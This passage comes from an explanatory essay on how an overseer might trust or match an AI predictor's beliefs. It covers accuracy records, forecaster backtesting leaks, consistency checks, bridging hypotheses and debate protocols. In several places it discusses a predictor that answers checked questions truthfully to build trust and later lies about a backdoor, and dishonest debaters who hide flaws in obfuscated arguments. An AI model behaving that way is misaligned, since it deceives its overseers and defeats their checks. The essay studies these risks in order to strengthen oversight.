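Twenty correct answers all but rule out guessing, but they don't help decide between the other two hypotheses. The odds between those two are 9 to 1 in every row because both predict the same answers, just as daylight photographs could not show whether the dog classifier worked at night. The record has also made the unwelcome hypothesis a hundred times more probable than it was initially.

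The choice between the two hypotheses therefore depends on the prior. One reason to favour the general hypothesis is that it is simpler, since the other adds an exception. A common way of setting priors halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it, so an exception that takes ten bits to describe would make a hypothesis about 1,000 times less probable at the start. But some exceptions add nothing to the description. Ramanujan's methods failed for prime numbers because they left out the complex zeros of the zeta function, not because he had added an exception for primes. Training may produce similar exceptions, because it selects a network for its answers on cases with known outcomes and puts no direct pressure on its other answers.

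Dai objected that the bad hypothesis could still have a probability of almost 50 per cent. Christiano's condition allows this, since priors in the ratio 51 to 49 would satisfy it. Dai was especially worried about schemes that rely on such judgments many times. If an overseer depends on ten predictors, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being right in general, the chance that all ten are right is only 35 per cent. At 51 per cent each, it is about one in a thousand. Dai asked whether the overseer would need to make the bad hypothesis's probability negligible.

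Christiano replied by asking where the 50 per cent figure came from. He added that a predictor that is right only in the cases someone checks is probably not catastrophic unless it is actively steering events towards disaster. This is a fair answer when bad advice is merely useless, but it is less reassuring when an unintended error can do great harm, as in a hurricane forecast. It also doesn't show that the prior odds are any better than Dai feared.

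An overseer can sometimes improve the odds that a predictor is right in general by finding a way to check claims that had seemed uncheckable. A predictor that is only guessing about those claims has a 50 per cent chance of getting each one right, so each correct answer doubles the odds. Five correct answers would raise odds of 9 to 1 to 288 to 1. Hardy was able to check Ramanujan in this way using Landau's work on primes, and Ramanujan failed the check.

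This remedy doesn't work in the case Christiano considers hard, where the predictor tells the truth to earn trust that it means to exploit later. Such a predictor would correctly answer any question it expected somebody to check, including questions that had only just become checkable. It might also need to lie only very rarely. One false statement about a backdoor among 10,000 answers is an error rate of 0.01 per cent, well within the bound for a program that passed 10,000 fresh tests. The overseer needs to know what the predictor is trying to achieve, which is a fact about its internal workings that its answers don't reveal. Christiano concludes that an overseer cannot epistemically dominate such a predictor without knowing this.

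### Reliability without transparency

Philosophers of science have debated whether scientists can be justified in believing the results of a computation that nobody can follow. Durán and Formanek argue in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that they can. Their theory, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. On this view, people can trust their eyesight without knowing any optics, and belief in a computer's result is justified if the computation is reliable in the relevant circumstances. Durán and Formanek were writing about simulations, but Durán later extended the theory to algorithms in general, as an alternative to the view that justification requires showing how an algorithm works inside.

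Under the theory, users should be able to give reasons for thinking that the process is reliable, and a track record is only one source of such reasons. Durán and Formanek list four: verification and validation (checking that a program calculates correctly and that its results match the world), robustness analysis (checking whether the results survive changes in the assumptions), the history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge.

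According to computational reliabilism, trust in the predictor in Dai's problem is justified only if the predictor is reliable for the kind of claim that nobody can check. A record of success can't show whether it is, because the record would be the same either way. Expert knowledge may give more reason for trust, for example if an expert knows that the unchecked claims involve the same physics as the checked ones, but any such reason has to come from outside the record.

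Rare disasters are another difficulty. The philosopher Paul Humphreys imagined a face-recognition system that nearly always identifies the right suspect but makes one egregious mistake. That mistake hardly changes the system's average accuracy, but Humphreys thought it could be bad enough that we would stop calling the system reliable.

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) accept the general approach but argue that the required reliability rises with the stakes. They give the example of someone who plans to pay in a cheque on Saturday because they remember that the bank is open then. We might say that this person knows the bank will be open if a delay would mean only a small fine, but we would expect them to check the opening hours first if a delay would be disastrous. On this view, no single error rate makes a predictor trustworthy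 for every use, and a record good enough for sorting photographs may be far too weak to justify an arrest.

They also argue that reliability depends on the user as well as the computer, because the same output can lead to reliable beliefs in one user and unreliable ones in another. Their main example is a rescue robot that explores dangerous buildings for the police. If its screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that a door is certainly there, while somebody who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot also draws a radiation map, which is designed for radiation from solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this could misread it in a laboratory contaminated by something else.

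Most users can't judge any of this for themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. Developers would have to describe to the certifiers the system's main parts, the problems they expect and what they have done about those problems. This makes the theory less attractive, since it was supposed to justify trust without anyone looking inside the system.

Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that a deep learning model's performance on new test cases can't by itself justify relying on it. The test cases normally come from the same source as the training cases, and training can produce many networks that do equally well on them but behave differently in use. The orbit networks that fitted ellipses and those that tracked forces may be an example. Many real quantities also have "fat tails", meaning that extreme values are much more common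 than a bell curve would suggest. Even a large test set will miss many of the extremes the network will meet. Scientists usually can't see what rule each network follows, so they can't use it to discard the bad ones.

Scientists trust many things they don't understand, and Duede considers whether a neural network could be one of them. Galileo improved his telescopes although nobody at the time could adequately explain how lenses bend light. Duede thinks this was reasonable because a physical process connected the telescope to what it showed. Once users had found the limits within which the instrument worked, they could rely on that process to continue. A computer simulation has no such connection to its subject, but scientists know which equations it solves and why its method gives approximately the right solution. With a neural network, they know every step of the arithmetic but not which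 principles it implements.

Duede also doesn't think that scientists can trust a network as they trust an expert. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word, but only because someone has examined the proof. If a network has reasons for its answers, nobody can examine them. Duede still believes that scientists can be justified in relying on networks, but he concludes that the justification must be of a new kind. He expects it to come from studying networks experimentally.

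Duede's contrast between networks and physical instruments is open to question. A finished network is a fixed function, and unless randomness is added, it gives the same output for the same input as dependably as mercury expands when heated. People learned the limits of thermometers largely by testing them, so it isn't obvious why they couldn't learn a network's limits the same way. The best answer is probably that only a few conditions affect a thermometer, whereas photographs can differ in millions of ways, and tests can cover only a tiny part of that range. But that is a difference of degree, so it doesn't put networks in a category of their own. Duede was also writing when most methods for explaining networks dealt with one output at a time. In the later experiments that recovered an ideal observer's probabilities from a network's activations, the pattern held across many inputs. Finally,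 Duede explains why a record of accurate predictions is not enough, but he says little about the new kind of justification an overseer would have to add to it.

### Testing forecasters on the past

AI forecasters estimate the probabilities of future events, so nobody can check a forecast on the day it appears, and building up a record may take months or years. Researchers therefore often use backtesting. They ask a forecaster about events that have already happened and try to restrict it to information from before those events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can leak to the forecaster.

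Sometimes the choice of questions reveals the answer. Suppose that in 2025 researchers ask a forecaster to predict, as of 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the forecaster knows that it is 2025 and that the researchers already have the answer, it can infer that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published test, and at least 10 per cent in another, allowed this kind of shortcut.

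Searching the web can also leak information about later events, even when the search engine returns only old pages. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic. The pages may have been genuine, but a modern search engine ranked them. Other pages carry the wrong date or have changed since publication.

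The forecaster may also have learned the outcome in training. Developers usually publish a cutoff date for a model's knowledge, but Paleka and colleagues regard it as a guideline. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023, but when a prompt told it that the cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. This may have been a guess, because newspapers in October were already discussing such a meeting. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date fails because models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge predates it.

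The error bound requires independent cases, and a long list of questions may contain few of them, even without leaks. Suppose the answers to 100 questions about 2025 all depend on who won the American election in 2024, and the two sides had equal chances. An honest forecaster answers 50 per cent to every question and gets a Brier score, or average squared error, of 0.25. Two reckless forecasters each assume a different winner and answer every question with certainty. One of them gets all 100 right and ranks first with a score of zero. An overseer who counted those answers as 100 independent successes would be badly misled, because they all depend on one lucky guess. Paleka and colleagues warn that comparing many forecasters can reward this sort of gamble, and suggest testing them over several separate periods.

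The usual test for leaked outcomes checks whether a model does better on events from before its cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this test can indicate leakage where there is none. They tested five leading models using only questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. A model has more information about the world near its cutoff, and that information gradually goes out of date, which produces the same pattern as leakage.

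Zhang and Stadie prove that no number of backtest scores can separate the two without some further information. The position is much the same as in Dai's problem, since honest knowledge and memorised answers can fit the same record equally well. A small leak can also make a surprisingly large difference. They model a leaked forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast and the true outcome:

P = (1 − w) × P(honest) + w × outcome

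Here the outcome is 1 or 0, and w is the weight given to the leaked information. The leak multiplies the error by 1 − w, and so multiplies the squared error by (1 − w)². If the honest forecast is 40 per cent and the event happens, the squared error is 0.36. With w at one half, the forecast becomes 70 per cent and the squared error falls to 0.09, so a weight of one half gives three quarters of the benefit of knowing the outcome.

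One way to tell leakage from general knowledge is to look for a sudden change in accuracy at the training cutoff. General knowledge should fade gradually, whereas a model can't have memorised outcomes from after the cutoff. Another way is to compare the model with a similar one that can't have seen the outcomes. To test such methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same 95 million tokens (words or pieces of words), except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions and the other's had those outcomes removed. On questions with 64 documents each, the copy that had seen the outcomes did better, with a Brier score 0.063 lower. On questions with no documents, the two copies did about equally well. Looking for a sudden change found the leak at the right date and found nothing significant in the copy that hadn't seen the outcomes.

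When Zhang and Stadie applied these methods to leading models, most of the apparent leaks disappeared. The exception was GPT-5.5. Its advantage over forecasts that related models had made in real time dropped suddenly at its December 2025 cutoff. Zhang and Stadie add that a model that passes these tests may still have small leaks.

### Checking forecasts before the outcome

An overseer can sometimes test a forecaster before outcomes are known, by asking it related questions and checking whether the answers are consistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) gives the example of a forecaster that puts the chance of a Democratic victory in a presidential election at 60 per cent, and of a Republican victory also at 60 per cent. If it is willing to bet at those odds, someone can sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the Democrats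 win and the other paying a dollar if the Republicans do. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar, so they gain at least 20 cents whoever wins.

Paleka and colleagues used guaranteed profits of this kind to measure inconsistency, and devised ten checks. One requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. Another requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of both. They then compared forecasters' consistency with their Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Violations of the rule about conditional probabilities correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions generated from news reports. For the check on opposites, the correlations were only 0.60 and −0.36. Some of the agreement arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

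Consistency can also improve without any gain in accuracy. A forecaster that answers 50 per cent to everything passes several of the checks. When Paleka and colleagues automatically adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one check, the model did better on that check, but neither its results on the others nor its accuracy reliably improved. Training a model to forecast seems to have a broader effect. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a small model trained this way became more consistent on most of the ten checks but less so on opposites.

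Coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate. As Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent is perfectly coherent. They asked 15 language models for the probabilities that a stock's return the next day would fall in various ranges, and calculated the largest profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the answers. This profit ranged from 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar staked, while the models' Brier scores, which measure accuracy, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Yet the two measures ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. For models like these, coherence is a useful early sign of accuracy. That could change if developers began training models to pass coherence checks, since a model can learn to be coherent without learning anything about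 stocks.

Most of these results compare whole models, but an overseer also needs to know which answers to doubt. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models with the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z)

Here z stands for the possible states of something the model has to infer, such as whether a news source is careful. Suppose a model gives a 70 per cent probability that the source is careful. It also gives a 90 per cent probability that a report is true if the source is careful, and 40 per cent if not. The probability that the report is true should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75 per cent. If the model gives 60 per cent when asked directly, at least one of its four answers must be wrong.

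The two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had average gaps of less than two percentage points. In all seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But the correlation means that an overseer can pick out doubtful answers without knowing the right ones. The gap alone doesn't show which estimate to correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers were usually worse when the gap was large, while for Claude Haiku 5.5 the figure calculated from the separate parts was worse on average.

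Consistency checks also help the overseer a little with claims that nobody can check directly, by linking them to claims it can test. For example, a forecast for 2028 may imply something about next year. To mislead people about 2028, a predictor would then have to contradict itself or risk being caught next year. But a capable predictor could give false answers that contradict nothing the overseer can test, and no check on its answers alone would expose them.

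The reasoning a model writes may contain information that its answers don't fully reflect. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model to reconcile GPT-5.1's forecasts on related questions, using the reasoning GPT-5.1 had written for each. GPT-5.1 could search the web for news when it made the forecasts. On questions published after the smaller model's release, this method reduced inconsistency by 82 to 90 per cent and the Brier score by 9.3 per cent. Moving the original probabilities to the nearest consistent set removed all the inconsistency but reduced the Brier score by only 2.8 per cent. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the written reasoning from the smaller model, its improvement in Brier score fell to 2.7 per cent. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore depended on evidence and arguments that GPT-5.1 had written down but not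 fully used in its probabilities.

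## How could an overseer recover beliefs by following the network's reasoning?

An overseer who can see inside a predictor can follow how it processes a question and try to arrive at the same beliefs themselves, rather than relying only on its accuracy record. How hard this is depends on how the predictor works. In an appendix to *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano goes through four cases, starting with the easiest. For each, he sketches how HCH, an imagined arrangement of people consulting copies of themselves, might match the predictor's beliefs if the people in it reason by Bayes' rule and can see the training data.

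### Deduction from learned axioms

The easiest predictor to follow starts from the facts of a case and some general premises, or axioms, and makes a short series of deductions. In Christiano's example, which seems to be about poker, the axioms include the rules of the game and the claim that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. Nobody supplied the axiom about Bob's eyes. The search that produced the predictor kept it because programs that used it predicted past cases well.

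An overseer can read the axiom but at first has no reason to believe it. Suppose that the training data cover 100 statements by Bob, of which 40 were lies and 60 were true. His eyes twitched during 28 of the lies and 18 of the true statements. If he twitches with probability 0.7 when lying and 0.3 when telling the truth, the probability of this record is

0.7²⁸ × 0.3¹² × 0.3¹⁸ × 0.7⁴² = 0.7⁷⁰ × 0.3³⁰

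If twitching has nothing to do with lying, the single twitch rate that fits best is 0.46, because he twitched 46 times in 100 statements. The probability of the observed twitches is then 0.46⁴⁶ × 0.54⁵⁴, about 2,700 times smaller than under the axiom. An overseer who gave the axiom prior odds of 1 to 100 should now give it odds of about 27 to 1.

The overseer can then repeat the predictor's deductions. Suppose that Bob claims to hold an ace and his eyes twitch. If he lies 40 per cent of the time, and his eyes twitch 70 per cent of the time when he lies and 30 per cent of the time when he tells the truth, the probability that he is lying now is 0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3), or 61 per cent. The predictor might output only that Bob will probably lose the hand, but an overseer who has followed the deduction also knows that he probably has no ace.

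The result depends heavily on the prior. A search may try very many possible signs of lying, and among 100,000 habits unrelated to lying, several would show a gap this large by luck. If the overseer therefore starts with odds of 1 to 100,000 on the axiom, the same record brings the odds to about 37 to 1 against it. A second hundred statements with the same pattern would bring them to about 74 to 1 in favour. The overseer needs more data in this case, but no new kind of insight, because they already understand the terms the axiom uses.

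### From atoms to Alice and Bob

Another predictor might answer questions by simulation. It models a physical situation, predicts what will happen using learned laws of motion, and reads the answer from the result. The overseer can test these laws the same way as the axiom about Bob's eyes, by running the model and checking how probable it makes the training data.

But the overseer can't recover everything the simulation implies just by believing the laws. In Christiano's atom-by-atom simulation of Alice and Bob talking in a room, the positions of the atoms determine what Alice will say next, but no atom is labeled "Alice". To learn anything about her, the overseer needs a bridging hypothesis, a proposed translation between the predictor's internal quantities and facts about the world. One such hypothesis might be that a certain cluster of atoms is Alice's throat and that certain pressure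 waves in the air are her words.

The overseer can test a bridging hypothesis against facts they know from another source, such as a recording of the conversation. They can also test it against what they know about people. For example, Alice can't be in two places at once, and she usually answers a question after Bob has asked it. Under a wrong translation, her answers would often come before his questions.

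The overseer can calculate how much evidence this takes. Suppose that specifying a translation takes 40 yes-or-no choices, so the overseer gives it a prior of 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. If a wrong translation would get each yes-or-no fact right half the time, then each fact the translation gets right doubles its odds. Forty such facts bring it to even odds, and 60 bring it to about a million to one in favour.

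The same arithmetic guards against using an elaborate codebook to credit a pocket calculator with medical knowledge. A codebook that lists the answers to 60 questions takes about 60 choices to specify, so its correct answers are no evidence that the calculator knows medicine. This helps define a reasonable ascription of beliefs as one where the computation, rather than the translation, produces the answers. The definition is still incomplete, because a translation that is short to write down may take an enormous calculation to apply.

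Christiano hopes that finding the right translation won't be much harder than finding the physical laws was. The search tested the predictor on its answers, so the predictor must already contain a way to get from atoms to answers. If the questions were about what Alice would say, it must contain a rule for turning air pressure into words, and the overseer can start from that rule. But a predictor trained only on questions about the temperature of the room would contain no such rule, even though its simulation would determine Alice's words just as precisely.

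Researchers have tested simple bridging hypotheses on real networks. For example, Liu and colleagues used linear probes to test whether some weighted sum of an orbit network's internal numbers stood for the force on the planet.

### A forecast from a matrix

People already understand deduction and simulation. Christiano's harder case is a predictor whose method works but doesn't resemble any familiar way of reasoning. Every question asks for a probability, such as the chance that the stock market will go up today. To answer, the predictor considers square tables of numbers, or matrices, that obey certain rules. It picks the one with the largest determinant, a single number calculated from all the entries, and gives one entry as its forecast. (Christiano uses the logarithm of the determinant, which is largest for the same matrix.)

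The procedure begins to make sense under a particular translation. Each row, and the matching column, stands for a property that is either true or false, such as X0, X1 and so on. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that Xi and Xj are both true. The entry where a property's row and column meet is the probability of that property alone, and the entry for X0 is the forecast. The predictor's rules then follow from the laws of probability:

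- If Xi is known to be true, the probability of Xi and Xj together equals the probability of Xj.
- If Xi and Xj together imply Xk, then Xi and Xj together are at most as probable as Xi and Xk together.
- For any numbers a, b and so on, the average value of (aX1 + bX2 + …)² can't be negative, where each X counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. A matrix that satisfies this condition is called positive semidefinite.

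Suppose that X0 is "the market will go up" and X1 is "the central bank will cut interest rates". Assume that a cut is certain to make the market go up, and that the probability of a cut is 0.4. The matrix also has a row for something already certain, for instance that the market is open. With p as the unknown probability of X0, the matrix is:

| | Certain fact | X0 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain fact | 1 | p | 0.4 |
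| X0 | p | p | 0.4 |
| X1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The entry for X0 and X1 together is 0.4 because X0 is true whenever X1 is. The determinant is

0.4 × (p − 0.4) × (1 − p)

The rules allow any p from 0.4 to 1. The determinant is 0.02 when p is 0.5, 0.036 when p is 0.7, and 0.02 when p is 0.9. It is largest at 0.7, halfway between 0.4 and 1, so the predictor forecasts a 70 per cent chance that the market will go up.

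In this small case, a person can make some sense of the answer, which amounts to assuming that the market is equally likely to rise or not if there is no cut. Nobody could find such a simple reading of a matrix with thousands of rows. The rules also don't ensure that the entries describe consistent beliefs. For example, a matrix can satisfy all three rules while giving each of three events a probability of 50 per cent, and each pair of events a 15 per cent chance of both happening and a 15 per cent chance of neither happening. These probabilities are inconsistent because at least two of the three events must have the same outcome, so the three pairs' chances of matching must add up to at least 100 per cent, but here they add up to 90.

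If the method forecasts the market well, that supports only the entry for X0. The rest of the matrix contains many beliefs that nobody has checked, perhaps including some about what the central bank will do. Christiano thinks an overseer could easily learn that the forecasts are good. The hard part is working out what the other entries mean and whether to trust them.

An overseer could look for an argument for why matrices with large determinants should contain accurate beliefs. Christiano says a kind of argument exists here, but he doesn't want the overseer to depend on it. Finding the argument might be much harder than finding the method, and a version that people could understand might be much longer than the method. He also expects that many good methods work even though no such argument exists for them.

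He suggests that the overseer instead compare explanations for the method's success. One is that the predictor's rules match facts about the world, and the matrix with the largest determinant also happens to give good forecasts. The other is that matrices with large determinants, translated correctly, tend to describe the world accurately. This would explain both why the predictor's rules match known facts and why its forecasts succeed. If it is simpler than two separate claims, it should have a higher prior, and an overseer who accepts it has reason to trust the whole matrix.

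The overseer reasons like a traveller who finds an unlabelled drawing. Its lines meet in the same pattern as the streets the traveller knows, and following one of them leads to the station. The drawing is probably a map of the city, since that is a simpler explanation than two coincidences. The traveller can then use it to find streets they haven't visited.

With the matrix, it is much less clear which explanation is simpler. Suppose the two separate claims take 50 bits each to state and the unified explanation takes 80. If each extra bit halves the prior, the unified explanation's prior is 2²⁰, or about a million, times higher than that of the two claims together. If the unified explanation takes 120 bits instead, the separate claims have the higher prior by the same factor. Nobody knows how to measure these lengths for a real network. Christiano calls the discussion "pretty speculative"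 and says he has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that applies here. He hopes the unified explanation will be preferred exactly when people would, on reflection, believe what the matrix implies.

That hope could fail even if the overseer could measure simplicity perfectly. In Ramanujan's case, the simpler hypothesis was wrong about the primes. Preferring unified explanations makes it reasonable to extend trust from checked beliefs to unchecked ones, but it doesn't guarantee that the unchecked ones are true.

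### A reasoner that designs another reasoner

In all these cases, the overseer starts to trust a method because it has worked in the past. But a capable system might devise a new method by reasoning and start using it with little or no testing, much as programmers often trust code they have just written. The overseer would then have no record of the new method's results to learn from.

Christiano supposes that a process f designs a new reasoning process g. People outside the system trust g because they trust f, and f trusts g. An overseer who epistemically dominates f knows whatever f knows about g, including any good reasons for expecting g to work. The overseer can then use f's knowledge as well as their own to try to match g's beliefs.

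Suppose f has forecast river levels for years and designs g to forecast floods in a valley with no measurements. If f chose g because the valley has the same soil and slopes as valleys where similar methods worked, the overseer can check that reason and adopt it. If f relied on a mistaken belief about the soil, the overseer can reject g before it makes any forecasts.

Christiano is tentatively optimistic about this case and worries much more about methods that work for opaque reasons. But the two problems can't be fully separated. If f's confidence in g comes from a learned instinct rather than from reasons that f could output, the overseer has to decide whether to trust the instinct, and so faces the problem of the matrix again.

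### Arguments with a hidden flaw

These sketches assume that an overseer such as HCH or a debate can carry out long reasoning by splitting it into parts that people can judge. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported a serious difficulty with this assumption in *Debate update*. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, and changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to cheat. For instance, to deal with ambiguous statements, they proposed letting a debater question a saved copy of an AI opponent, which wouldn't know what had been said since. But they found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could find the mistake.

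They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that it is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime, picks a number X in the range where a factor might be, and says that there is no factor below X and none above it. At least one of these last two claims must be false, but an honest opponent who could reliably tell which one is false could factor the number.

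In the earlier debate about how many primes there are below some number, the honest debater could win by showing which half of the range contained the error, because the debaters could count the primes in each half. With RSA-2048, the honest debater can only reply that one of the dishonest debater's claims must be wrong. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest debater's proof that the number is composite. If the judge checks a few steps of each argument, they will almost certainly find no errors in either.

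Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in a fairly short proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. The arguments about physics were harder to distinguish, and as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they studied.

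In their recipe, a debater starts with any answer, true or false. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the process. After many repetitions, the debater has either defended a true answer or collected many false but plausible claims with which to defend a false one.

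Honest arguments can be just as long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano set out two that already had around 30 steps with less than half of each argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single step to side with the honest debater. If an argument needs 100 independent steps and each is 99 per cent likely to be right, the chance that they are all right is 37 per cent. A judge who can't be more than 99 per cent sure of each step therefore has good reason to doubt even a correct argument.

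Recovering a network's beliefs from its reasoning is difficult if the network didn't reach its answer by steps a person could follow. It may instead have learned concepts that let it answer quickly, just as experts often know things from experience that they can't justify to a layperson. An argument for the answer in human terms may then be enormously long, and the network's own concepts may not help it find mistakes in that argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even when an AI system's own computation is short, a version humans can judge may be too long for the system to write out. Debaters therefore have to choose which parts to examine.

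Computer scientists can state the loss in terms of classes of problems. Irving and colleagues had shown that perfect debaters could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes an astronomical amount of time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have realistic computing power, judges could trust only conclusions in a much narrower class called MA. For problems in this class, a debater can supply a proof that a judge can check quickly using random choices. They saw two ways forward: finding kinds of argument in which debaters can reliably locate flaws, or grounds for trusting what a network has learned from its training data.

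### Estimating where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes debate rules that don't require the honest side to find the flaw in an argument. One AI debater, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and breaks it down further. After a set number of rounds, a human judges the last subclaim.

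Suppose the prover divides the possible values of RSA-2048's smaller factor into ten ranges and claims of each one that it doesn't contain the factor. The estimator knows that exactly one claim is false but not which, so it gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. A prover who knew where the factor was could show that one of these probabilities was badly wrong. A prover who doesn't know will probably pick a range without the factor, where the estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If the prover divides that range into ten smaller ones, the estimator can give each new claim a 99 per cent chance, and the likely error shrinks to one point. The dishonest debater is now the one at a disadvantage because the factor is hard to find.

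The prover earns rewards by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. In each round, the average payment is

weight × direction × (new estimate − old estimate)

The direction is 1 if the prover called the old estimate too low and −1 if the prover called it too high. The new estimate is the probability of the whole claim implied by the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims. If the old estimate was 50 per cent, the prover called it too low, and the new estimate is 80 per cent, the prover gains 0.3 times the weight and the estimator loses the same amount. In the last round, the human's verdict replaces the new estimate. The weight grows each round, so an estimator that lies consistently for several rounds can lose more at the end than it gained earlier.

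The protocol works for honest provers only if their arguments are stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of changing between true and false,

P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose the claim is that most of 99 studies find a drug effective, and 66 of them do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. If 17 picked at random were wrong, each of the 66 would have about a one in four chance (17/66) of being wrong, and the conclusion would certainly change, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 studies found the drug effective, a single error would overturn the claim, and ρ would be 50.

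Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover who has a stable argument and can answer all its subclaims can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d depends on the number of rounds. They also proved that for every dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the average reward below this level by an amount proportional to how often the prover's answers are wrong, apart from a small error. The prover therefore maximizes its reward by answering nearly all questions correctly. An early version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and three additional authors corrected the definition in the July 2026 version.

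The estimator may need more computing power than the prover. The amount that the proof allows for includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, and would be 2²⁹⁷ for a vote among 99 studies. The guarantee would be most useful for arguments that rest on many pieces of evidence, since these tend to be the most stable, but it is least practical for them unless the prover can group the evidence.

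*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler rules for the same kinds of problem. The prover states which subclaims are true. The opponent then either wins at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors, or picks a subclaim to pursue. Suppose the prover claims that 66 of the 99 studies support the drug, when fewer than half do. At least 17 of those 66 claims must then be false, so an opponent who knows nothing about the studies can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a one in four chance of finding a false one.

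When each claim rests on 99 others and the debate goes down three levels, the opponent has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending at a false claim that a human can reject. Three hundred such debates would catch the prover with about 99 per cent probability, whereas checking everything at the bottom level would require judging about 970,000 claims. Honesty is also the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the guarantee against dishonest provers holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator may need a different strategy for each prover.

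Both protocols reject correct arguments that are too fragile, such as mathematical proofs, which one wrong step can invalidate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and debate only the rest. Li and colleagues proved that no set of rules can do substantially better than theirs if it uses only human verdicts on individual claims and makes no further assumptions about how those verdicts relate to each other.

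These protocols therefore protect an overseer from false claims better than they bring out everything a network knows. A network may have a true belief but find only a fragile argument for it, or only one with steps it can't judge itself. It could then fail to defend the belief under either set of rules, and the overseer wouldn't come to share it. Epistemic dominance requires the overseer to match such beliefs too.

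Training also might not produce debaters that follow the intended strategies. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models as prover and estimator on questions about long passages of text. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and in a sample debate it gave nearly every subclaim a probability close to one half. The prover hardly changed during training, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what this sort of training can teach, and not merely to scale. But their largest model had only 8 billion parameters, and models that can't break a claim into relevant parts are a poor test of a protocol that requires this. They also didn't test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.

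Other forms of debate have given more encouraging results with stronger models. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with advice from a single AI system on problems in code, logic and mathematics. Debate helped when the judge was above a certain level of ability, for example when Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged. An overseer below that level can't expect the same benefit.

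### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

A debater has to justify a belief in steps that the overseer already understands. The overseer could instead try to learn the network's own concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

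They looked for positions where AlphaZero considered two lines of play and clearly preferred one of them. They recorded the network's internal numbers, z, along both lines, and had a computer search for a set of weights, v, such that

v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(rejected line)

The dot means multiplying each internal number by its weight and adding up the results. The search favoured solutions with mostly zero weights. Each set of weights was a candidate for a concept AlphaZero used to choose its moves.

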